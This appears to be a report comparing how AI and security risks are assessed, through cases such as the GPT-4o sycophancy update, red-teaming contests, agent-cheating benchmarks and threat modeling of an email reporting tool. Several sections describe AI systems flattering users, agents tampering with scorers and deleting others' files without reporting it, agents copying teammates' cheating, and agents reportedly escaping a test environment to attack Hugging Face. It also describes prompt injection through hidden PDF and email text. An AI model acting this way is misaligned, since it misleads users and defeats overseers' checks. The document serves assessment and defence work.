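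OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of use involved a very large number of conversations.

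OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) criticised this account as "relatively thin" and compared the longer one of 2 May to a good postmortem of a computer outage.

In its longer account, OpenAI describes how the fault probably arose. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As with the Nimrod and the Cruise robotaxi, testing the parts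 separately did not reveal what they would do together.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI had four main checks for an update like this one:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Whether the model felt helpful and behaved as OpenAI intended | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
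| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Not reported |
| A/B test | How a small number of real users responded to the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of these tested for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement by an AI model. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage sycophancy. But it had not told the hands-on testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

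OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh good scores and happy users. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, because somebody probably has a vague objection to most updates, and a company that held back an update for every such objection would release very little.

But the A/B test was poor evidence against this objection. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, and people often like being flattered. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them. OpenAI had also just used thumbs-up ratings to train the model, so whatever behavior that training had encouraged was likely to score well in the test.

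This failure combines two of the five kinds of miss. It was not asked about, because OpenAI had no test for flattery. It was also found but not acted on, since some testers noticed a problem and the company released the model anyway. The second label fits less well, because testers who said the model seemed "slightly off" had not identified what was wrong.

A threat model might have prompted OpenAI to test for sycophancy, since tracing users' ratings from the chat window into training would have given someone good reason to ask which answers people reward. But OpenAI already knew about the risk in general. It lacked a way to measure sycophancy and a rule that allowed it to stop a release over testers' doubts.

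OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. The promise about qualitative evidence matters most here, because a sycophancy test would not help with the next fault that nobody has thought to measure.

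### How much newer models flatter people

There is little public evidence on whether the problem has improved. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched a public record of its results in December 2026. It includes a sycophancy benchmark, on which the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a score of 17.0%.

A figure like this means little unless readers know what the testers counted as flattery. Cheng (2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for a model that affirms the user's actions or self-image, as opposed to agreeing with a factual claim. If a user says they think they did something wrong and the model assures them they didn't, it contradicts them but may still be flattering them. A test of whether models abandon correct facts under pressure would not detect this. It is also hard to judge from one answer, because the user may have done nothing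 wrong.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, of which 328 (9%) are labeled "sycophancy". Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model assigned the labels. Many come from sites popular with programmers, and people who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it. The collection shows that some users still notice sycophancy, but not how common it is or whether it is worse than in April 2025.

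### What attacking a system adds to describing it

OpenAI normally reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. It considered the GPT-4o update fairly subtle and did not report red-teaming it. A conventional red team might still have missed the updated model's flattery if it had focused on malicious users, as most of the safety tests did.

Microsoft's red team works more broadly. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations. Its first piece of advice is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. Testers should start with the potential harm and work backwards to how it could come about, much as threat modelers do.

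Testers can decide which tests to skip based on what the system can do, and which risks matter most based on where it is used. For example, a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of biology may not need a test for help with biological weapons. The same model could help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and a mistake in a patient's record is much more likely to hurt somebody than one in a novel.

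For each operation, the team records the system, the person it is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the resulting harm. That person can be an ordinary user who means no harm. In one operation, testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, and held long conversations with a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it. They also complain that most safety research assumes an attacker. A team that tested GPT-4o this way would have had a much better chance of noticing that it encouraged people's worst ideas.

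Two other operations show what testing adds to a document. In one, the testers found that a model that usually refused dangerous written requests was much easier to misuse through images. A form might accurately record that the model had safety training without showing that the training worked better for text than for images. In the other, a video-processing application relied on an outdated component through which an attacker could reach internal systems. This was an ordinary software flaw, unrelated to the AI. The owners could have described the application's design accurately without mentioning the flaw, because it was in the version of the component they were running.

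Red-teaming is therefore most useful for checking answers that would otherwise be taken on trust. It doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the problems it finds, and at Microsoft that job belongs to the product teams rather than the red team. It also misses some flaws. Microsoft's testers had used prompt injection to extract private data in a variety of operations, but Copilot still had the EchoLeak flaw.

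### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

The clearest evidence that a written rule is a weak safeguard comes from a public competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute sponsored it and helped with the judging. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces, such as a clinic or a shop. The agents ran on 22 models from leading developers.

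The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. The agents had explicit policies, so an official filling in a form about any of them could have correctly answered yes to "Has the agent been told not to disclose other people's records?"

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The published rate of 12.7% is higher because it is a share of sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Attacks hidden in material the agent reads, such as the white-text email, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. This difference can help an organisation decide where to spend money on defences, since an assistant that reads outside email is at greater risk than one that only answers the organisation's own staff.

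Since every model failed, a buyer learns very little about a system from the fact that testers broke it. The buyer needs to know how much effort the attack took and what the attacker could do afterwards. A report could describe both an agent that reveals a lunch menu after 5,000 attempts and one that sends out medical records after five as "vulnerable to prompt injection", although the risks are very different.

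The models' size and general ability were only weakly related to how well they resisted attacks. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is safer, or that these 2025 results apply to the models of late 2026.

### The same 25 scenarios for every agent

Gray Swan's tracker is more standardised. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

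Every model faces the same 25 scenarios, and the score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
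| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The benchmark is a kind of template, since it tests every model on the same scenarios, yet the models' results differ widely. By contrast, the question about personal data in the first section got the same answer for an email assistant and a payroll system. A standard test can distinguish between systems because it records what the agent does. If Gray Swan had instead sent developers a form asking "Does your agent cheat?", the answers would probably have been much more alike.

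Small differences in the table deserve little weight because each variant of a scenario has only five runs. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8%, however, is far too large to be due to chance. The benchmark also counts only the cheating that its judges detect. In a separate study of cheating, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its own figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

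A good score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the tracker's results for prompt injection, where Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. That ranking matters more than the cheating ranking when choosing an email assistant.

Agents may also behave differently in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and had its work accepted, 94% cheated too, including kinds of agents that rarely cheated alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that runs agents in teams therefore can't rely on scores from testing them alone.

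Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

### Who does the testing, and what they look for

Feffer and Sinha (2024) conclude in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that red-teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". What red-teaming finds depends heavily on who does the testing. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model. If a company had picked three participants at random, there would have been about a 40% chance that none of them had broken a model. Many participants may have made only a few attempts, and a company would choose testers more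 carefully, but two competent teams can still get different results on the same system.

Testers also need the right knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues use language models to judge simple cases, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but they bring in experts for medicine and cybersecurity. When they tested a model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, its safety behaviour carried over surprisingly well from English. They don't assume this would hold for languages with less training data, or that people in every culture would consider the same answers harmful.

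Testers' instructions matter as much as their skill. OpenAI's testers had spent significant time with the new GPT-4o and knew the company's rules well. They noticed the model's tone but had not been told to look for flattery. Instructions can also narrow people's attention, as the forms in Johnson and Heidari's classroom seemed to do, so it makes sense to let some testers explore freely.

Some harms are hard to provoke in a test session. Flattery may cause most of its harm over months, as someone comes to rely on a chatbot that approves of every decision. A tester who spends an afternoon with it sees only pleasant answers. In its first account, OpenAI admitted a similar mistake. It had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

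Harms to groups are difficult to test for a different reason, which is that a single output may not reveal them. A picture of a male boss and a female secretary isn't a failure by itself, because many such offices exist. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's team wrote prompts that didn't specify people's gender, ran each one 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. This method is closer to a survey than an attack, and an ordinary red team could spend weeks trying to break the generator without collecting the numbers needed to reveal the bias.

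### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a company tests a system and finds no failures. If the system really fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we can set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

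The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. Cruise's first million miles were weak evidence about rare accidents for the same reason.

Even a low limit on the failure rate can allow a lot of harm. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had one conversation a week in which flattery could be dangerous, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 500,000 failures a week. To bring the limit down to one in a million, OpenAI would need three million trials without a failure.

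The formula also requires the trials to be independent and representative of the cases the company cares about, and red-team attacks are neither. Participants in the 2025 competition got immediate feedback and used it to improve their next attempt. One good idea can lead to hundreds of successes, and 1,000 variations of a bad idea provide little more information than the first attempt.

Red-team attacks also don't represent future use. Ordinary users don't send messages designed to break the system, so it may fail far less often for them than for a red team. A determined criminal may have more time or a better idea than the testers, and so succeed far more often. The chance of failure, *p*, has no single value because it depends on who is trying and how hard. A report of 10,000 failed attacks therefore shows that these testers didn't succeed with these methods, but it doesn't establish a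 failure rate below 0.03%. The report is more useful if it also describes the testers' skills, their instructions and the hours they spent.

The formula works better for faults that ordinary users run into by accident. OpenAI's A/B test had roughly the right sample for this because it involved real people with everyday requests, but it mainly measured what they liked. The expert testers came closer to checking for such faults but had only their own conversations to go on. With users' permission, reviewers could have read one random conversation from each of 3,000 people in the A/B test and checked whether the model had encouraged a harmful plan or belief. If they had found no cases and missed none, the upper limit on the rate of such conversations among similar users would have been about 0.1%. With the April update, they might well have found a case long before the 3,000th conversation.

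## Threat modeling tested on an AI system and in a city's cyber defense

Threat modelers, unlike red-teamers, don't see their attacks succeed, so it's harder to tell whether they have found the threats that matter. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three methods on a company's AI tool and compared the results with a general list of risks. More evidence comes from ordinary software security, including a study in which researchers trained New York City's cyber defenders and then followed them for months.

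### From an email attachment to a customer report

The company's tool turns customers' emails into market reports. AI agents read the emails and attached PDFs, weed out duplicates, prepare the customer's records and write a report for that customer. The full data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The parts that use AI work like this:

- PDF processing takes in email attachments and puts out metadata and a status message.
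- Email processing takes in validated emails and puts out processed email data and another status message.
- Record preparation takes in customer records and puts out a cleaned-up version.
- Report generation takes in the cleaned-up records and some authorisation data, and puts out the customer's report.

STRIDE has four steps, as Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) describe in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Analysts draw the diagram and write down their assumptions. They match each element to the kinds of threat that can affect it, go through a checklist for each match, and document the threats that apply. Only three of the six kinds apply to a data flow, and the others concern the people or processes at either end. For the email attachments, the result might look like this:

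| Kind of threat | Where it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Sender | A stranger poses as a customer |
| Tampering | Data flow | Someone changes the sales figures in a PDF on its way to the company |
| Repudiation | Sender | A customer denies having sent a PDF that changed a report |
| Information disclosure | Data flow | An eavesdropper reads the PDF |
| Denial of service | Data flow | A flood of huge PDFs stops genuine ones from getting through |
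| Elevation of privilege | PDF process | A malformed PDF exploits a bug and runs the attacker's code |

The assumptions determine which of these stay on the list. If the team has good reason to assume the mail connection is encrypted, it can drop the eavesdropper.

A company could deal with all six threats and still be open to prompt injection. Suppose a genuine customer sends a PDF containing a hidden instruction for the AI to include competitors' sales figures in the next report. Nobody has faked an identity or altered the file in transit. An analyst who already knows about prompt injection could classify it as elevation of privilege, but other analysts would be unlikely to think of it from the six headings.

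To add this threat, the team traces the hidden line through the diagram. If the AI copies the line from the PDF into the customer's record, it reaches the report generator, and the report then goes to the attacker. The authorisation data is the obvious place to stop this. The attack fails if ordinary software uses that data to block access to other customers' records, but the hidden line may override the data if it is only more text for the model to read. The team can ask the developer who built that step which is the case.

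The setting also affects how serious a threat is. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies STRIDE to language-model systems and rates wasting a model's tokens as more severe in its example scenario than in its general list. The attacker in the scenario needs no special access, which makes success more likely. The same would be true of the reporting tool if it accepts mail from strangers.

### Three methods and a list of ten risks

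Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues chose their three methods from 337 search results. The AI-as-a-Service framework adds attacks on machine learning to STRIDE. ADMIn sorts attacks by whether they target the training data, the model or its inputs. ThreatFinderAI comes with software that draws on public catalogs of AI threats. The researchers applied each method to the four AI-aided processes and their data flows, and then compared the threats with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications:

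| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
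| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |

Together, the three methods covered only four of the nine applicable risks, no more than ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI covered alone.

The missed risks matter for this tool. The company gets its language model from a supplier, so a fault or change there could affect every report. But none of the methods had a symbol for a supplier's software or a list of threats that come from it. Misinformation is an even more obvious danger, because a customer could act on a false figure in a market report.

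The result for prompt injection is debatable because the AI-as-a-Service framework does include a similar threat, "evasion" attacks, in which an outsider manipulates the input to change what the model does. A good analyst could easily get from evasion to prompt injection. The researchers counted only clear matches, which is reasonable, but a stricter or looser rule would have changed the table.

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI correctly flagged prompt injection at all four processes, but the company still needs someone to trace the attack's path to learn that it most likely enters through the emails and PDFs.

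Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including the one about the effort regular use would take. ADMIn scored lower for finding relevant threats, probably because many of its attacks target the training of models, which the company doesn't do. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", so at least some of the people who knew the system best learned of a danger they hadn't considered. However, the developers had only read a summary of the results and hadn't used the methods themselves.

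The study is also limited because it covers one system and researchers did the analysis. A busy team at the company might have found less. The study measured the methods against a generic list, so it didn't count threats specific to this tool, which are the main thing a threat model should add. The list also doesn't show whether any of the missed risks could cause real damage here. ThreatFinderAI had a slight advantage because one of its catalogs, like the list, comes from OWASP. The study is good evidence that these methods have gaps, but it can't show whether a threat model finds more than a form does.

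### Failures without an attacker

A false figure in a report can hurt a customer even if nobody attacks the tool. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that security threat modeling is the wrong method for finding such harms. Security engineering protects a system from outside threats, so harms that the system itself causes fall under safety engineering. By this definition, the inaccurate Copilot summaries found in the Dutch assessment are also a safety problem.

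Khlaaf also warns against carelessly borrowing safety engineers' methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part of a machine could fail and work out the consequences. This suits hardware, because parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often, but software fails because of its design. If the reporting tool reads "1.500" as one and a half when the customer means fifteen hundred, it may well make the same mistake for every customer who writes numbers that way. A list of part failures is unlikely to include this error, because no part has broken.

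Khlaaf considers System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) more useful for failures that arise from how parts interact. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed the method. Analysts list the commands that people and machines give and work out when each would be dangerous. In the reporting tool, the command "send this report to this customer" is dangerous if the figures are wrong, if the report contains another customer's data, or if it goes out before anyone has read it. An analyst could identify the risks of misinformation and excessive agency this way in a few minutes, though the researchers didn't try STPA on the tool.

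Khlaaf also proposes that AI developers borrow from driverless cars the "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For the reporting tool, it might cover the languages customers write in, the layout of their PDFs and the person who checks each report. Assessors then consider every category in a fixed set, such as users, protected characteristics and routes of attack, even if it doesn't look risky. The method is partly a template, but the answers apply to only one system.

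The argument is persuasive about FMEA, but Khlaaf's paper argues a position without testing whether any method finds more failures than another. It also doesn't settle how to estimate the likelihood of a harm, which an assessor needs to know to decide what to fix first. The objection to threat modeling applies only if analysts limit themselves to attackers.

### How much trained analysts overlook

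Even with a good method, people miss things. Scandariato and colleagues taught STRIDE to 57 final-year master's students and had them analyse a newspaper's digital publishing system. In the first two years of the study, ten teams took part. The average team found 21 correct threats, overlooked 39 and reported 5 that didn't apply. Four more teams analysed a version with some security built in, and did slightly worse:

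| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Share of threats overlooked | 64% | 69% |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |

Teams' results varied widely around the average. One team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find more threats, but teams that thought the search was harder tended to, so finding the work easy may be a sign that a team has missed threats. The students generally didn't realise how much they had missed.

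These figures are bad for a method that is supposed to be thorough, but they don't mean that real teams miss two-thirds of the danger. The students were beginners with about ten days to finish. The researchers also counted every applicable entry in STRIDE's catalog as a threat, however minor, so a team that found the 20 worst threats and ignored 40 minor ones would have scored badly.

The number of threats found is therefore a poor measure of quality. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared a technique that considers risk from the start with one that leaves it until the end. Participants who started with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and worked out the attacks in more detail. The others found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early.

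Scandariato and colleagues also have some evidence that STRIDE is better than unstructured thought. The four teams in the third year wrote security requirements before and after the analysis. Beforehand, all four assumed that users would log in somehow, although the assignment explicitly covered logins. Afterwards, they required strong passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring for repeated guesses. This suggests that a method can miss most of a catalog and still leave a team much better prepared, though there were very few teams and they may have improved partly because it was their second attempt.

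### Threat models drafted by AI

Language models could help tired or inexperienced analysts by producing a long list of threats in seconds. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, a tool that drafts threat models with generative AI, and compared more than 8,000 of its threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. The AI's descriptions were easier to read than the experts' and similar in meaning. The tool also matched 85.4% of its threats to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods.

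Similarity in meaning is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tool produced more than 30 threats for each one from an expert, and some were bound to resemble the experts' threats. Scoring threats by how well they match a public catalog may also favor generic ones. The hidden line in the customer's PDF is harder to match than "An attacker steals a password," which applies to nearly every system, but it is far more useful to the company.

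*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tests models on a narrower task, assigning a written description of a threat to the right STRIDE categories. The researchers check the labels by hand. This could save analysts some clerical work, but only after someone has found the threat.

Language models have improved a lot since 2025, so newer ones would probably write better drafts than AegisShield did. But even an excellent model is limited to the information the team gives it. If the diagram leaves out the step where PDF text enters the customer's record, the draft will probably leave out the attack that depends on it. A developer who knows the system should compare the draft with the code and give each threat a simple test, such as emailing the tool a PDF with a harmless hidden instruction.

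### New York's cyber defenders

The best evidence that threat modeling improves security comes from New York City Cyber Command, which protects the systems of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues trained 25 of the command's 67 staff in threat modeling, which none of the 25 had used at work before (*The Battle for New York*, 2018).

The researchers taught a method from military strategy called Center of Gravity. Staff name their objective, list the things they rely on and pick the one everything else depends on. Then they work out what that thing needs, what could go wrong with each need, and who or what could cause it, whether by attack or by accident. Finally, they plan a defence.

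Each person's training consisted of a one-hour class, which used the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* as an example, and a one-hour individual session on their own job. They took 37 minutes on average to complete an analysis. They proposed 147 defences, and by their own account 64% were new or improved on what the city had. Two senior managers judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats, though only 16 had enough detail to carry out immediately.

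The researchers then checked the city's logs 120 days later:

| New defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| A second login step for 80 accounts | It stopped attempts from abroad to take over five privileged accounts |
| 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring | Staff verified and responded to 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A 24-hour trial that invited outside researchers to look for flaws | They found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server |

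These results come from real attacks, unlike those of the company study and the student experiment. But there was no comparison group, and the participants were volunteers who each had an expert's help for an hour and whose managers supported the project. An equally intensive effort based on a good checklist might have done just as well. The figure of 541 attempts also needs careful interpretation, because new sensors on unmonitored computers will nearly always detect something, and the claim that every attempt could have led to a successful attack or an outage comes from the city's lead engineer for the sensors.

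Many of the defences were standard advice. A form could easily include the question "Do all privileged accounts have a second login step?" The city already followed the applicable compliance standards, yet part of its network lacked this step until staff added it. Before the training, 13 of the 25 participants weren't sure which security policies or programmes applied to their work. So the forms were failing partly because people didn't know about them or use them.

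Other findings would have been hard to get from a form. Four participants realised that the city's security relied too much on personal relationships, which could disappear when officials left. One suggested solution was a written agreement with law enforcement agencies to share information about threats.

The follow-up mattered at least as much as the method. Within a week, six participants had turned a wall of their main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, which they worked on in two-week rounds. Managers later adopted it formally. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 said they had put at least one of their defences in place. New York's defenders had managers who tracked the work, whereas many product teams at the streaming company found problems but couldn't get time from engineers to fix them.

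### What full compliance leaves open

The city's experience with compliance standards is not unusual. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) reviewed three American security standards line by line, for federal tax information, credit card payments and the electric grid. They found 148 security problems that could remain even if an organisation followed every word, such as undefined deadlines and duties not clearly assigned to anyone.

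Four experts who work with the standards then reviewed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere and rejected 3. The researchers had included the most serious problems among the 49, so the experts might have confirmed a smaller share of the other 99. But the experts' jobs depend on these standards, so they had little reason to exaggerate the flaws.

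All four experts had seen auditors use a standard as a checklist, even if it was never meant as one. Certification also doesn't guarantee security. Auditors certified in September 2013 that the retailer Target met the credit card standard, and Target suffered a massive data breach that November.

The study doesn't count the attacks that the standards prevent, so it can't show that organisations would be better off without them. The researchers did find that the standards are hard to correct. They found no clear process for reporting a flaw in any of the three, and by publication their work had led to one change, in the credit card standard. Until the standards are corrected, organisations have to fill the gaps themselves, and *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) reports that providers of essential services such as electricity and healthcare do this by adding their own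 security measures.

### A short checklist and fewer insurance claims

Some checklists seem to work very well. Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for organisations that have basic protections in five areas, such as firewalls and software updates. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, testers also examine the organisation's systems. In her 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and that this proved the scheme's value.

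It doesn't quite prove that. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations (fewer than 1%) had a certificate. Organisations that volunteer for a security scheme are probably more careful than the rest. Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) partly supports this. Organisations with a current or past certificate rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that had never had one. The certified organisations, past and present, also thought it very likely that they would have adopted the protections anyway, though they may be overconfident.

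For example, suppose 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, and the certificate has no effect. Suppose also that every certified firm is careful but only a fifth of the others are. Then 1% of certified firms and 8.2% of the others will make a claim, so the certificate would appear to cut claims by 88%.

Selection is unlikely to explain the whole 92% difference, though, because careful firms would then have to be at least 12.5 times less likely to claim than careless ones. There is also a technical reason to expect a real effect. In a 2015 test cited by Pye Tait Consulting, the scheme's protections dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet, compared with none when the protections were absent.

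An earlier figure of 80% fewer claims may be a fairer comparison because, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), it compares organisations with the same insurance policy. Those organisations could still differ in how careful they are. CyberSmart also mentions that many certificates come with free insurance. Some firms may forget they have it and so not claim after an attack.

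Better evidence would come from organisations that were required to get certified. The wealth manager St James's Place requires all its partner firms to have Cyber Essentials Plus certification, and reports about 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. Since careless partners had to get certified too, selection bias is a much smaller problem. But IASME runs the scheme, the figure comes from the company itself, and other security improvements at the time may have helped. A government could get a clearer answer by offering free certification to a random half of the small firms that apply for it and comparing the two halves a year later.

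The scheme works, to the extent it does, because most of the attacks it covers are the same everywhere. Criminals scan the internet for out-of-date software without needing to know anything about the firm that runs it, so five sets of basic protections can help a law firm and a factory equally. The customer with the hidden line in a PDF exploits how one tool handles one kind of file, and this could happen while the company holds a valid certificate.

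## How the cases compare, and how forms and threat models can be combined

A more specific assessment method doesn't always do better. Cyber Essentials uses the same questions for every organisation and seems to prevent many common attacks, while three threat modeling methods applied to a single AI tool missed more than half of the risks on a standard list.

| Case | Kind of assessment | How specific | What it found | What it missed | Kind of miss | What exposed the miss |
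|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's employment insurance system | Questionnaire | Generic | Low impact (Level I) | Unknown | Unknown | No outside check |
| Streaming company | Questionnaire with a trained helper | Generic questions, specific answers | Harm to artists with few tracks, among others | No known incident, but many problems stayed unfixed | Found but not acted on | Staff interviews |
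| Microsoft's form for Copilot | DPIA template | Mostly generic | Stolen passwords, staff who see too much | Prompt injection | Not asked about | EchoLeak |
| NHS England, Copilot | DPIA | Partly specific | Weak file permissions | Prompt injection as a risk to rate | Answered on trust | EchoLeak |
| Danish agencies, Copilot | DPIA | Specific to three uses | Eleven risks, including false answers | Prompt injection as a risk to rate | Answered on trust | EchoLeak |
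| Dutch universities and schools, Copilot | DPIA with network tests | Specific | Undisclosed data collection, wrong sources | None known | – | – |
| South Wales Police | DPIA and equality assessment | Partly specific | Intrusion into privacy | Whether the software was biased | Answered on trust | A court case |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Three assessments and bias tests | Specific | Bias in early versions | Bias among new applicants | Answered on trust (a loose fit) | The city's own live trial |
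| Hugging Face | Model cards | Standard headings | Mostly bias and technical limits | Most malicious uses | Often no answer at all | Comparison with incidents |
| Epic's sepsis model | Information sheet | One model, other hospitals | Accuracy of 0.76–0.83 | Accuracy of 0.63 at Michigan | Answered on trust | A test by the hospital |
| Nimrod | Safety case | Specific | The fire hazard | Its seriousness and the likely source of fuel | Rated too low | A fatal fire |
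| Cruise | Safety report and crash statistics | Specific to one fleet | Fewer crashes than human drivers | A car that moves with a person underneath | Unknown | A crash |
| Anthropic's February 2026 report | Risk report | Specific | A novice's path to a weapon | Contractors with unfiltered access | Not asked about | The company's later review |
| GPT-4o update | Tests and expert trials | Specific | Testers' unease | Flattery | Not asked about, and not acted on | Use after release |
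| Email reporting tool | Three threat modeling methods | Specific | Four of nine listed risks | Supplier faults, excessive agency and others | Not asked about | Comparison with a list |
| New York City | Threat modeling | Specific | Weak logins, unmonitored computers | None known | – | – |

### Whether specificity explains the results

In these cases, the more specific assessments weren't consistently better. The Nimrod's safety case described one type of aircraft in detail but was wrong about its fire protection, while the streaming company's general questions helped teams find harms specific to music. Specific assessments can also leave out the right question. Of the four rows marked "not asked about", only Microsoft's is for a generic form.

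The most common kind of miss is an answer that someone accepted without testing it. Apart from Amsterdam, the organisations in those rows relied at least partly on what a supplier told them. A threat model would have helped them see what to doubt, but someone would still have had to run the test.

Outsiders or real events exposed most of the misses, which seems to favour independent review. But this pattern is partly built into the comparison, because a failure that the writers found in time wouldn't count as a miss. A reviewer can also be independent in name only, like the Nimrod's adviser, which approved reports it hadn't read. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62–87% of the 76 experts surveyed, depending on the risk, agreed that outside audits before release would be effective. But 70–86% said the same of risk assessments before release, so they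 didn't consider audits clearly better.

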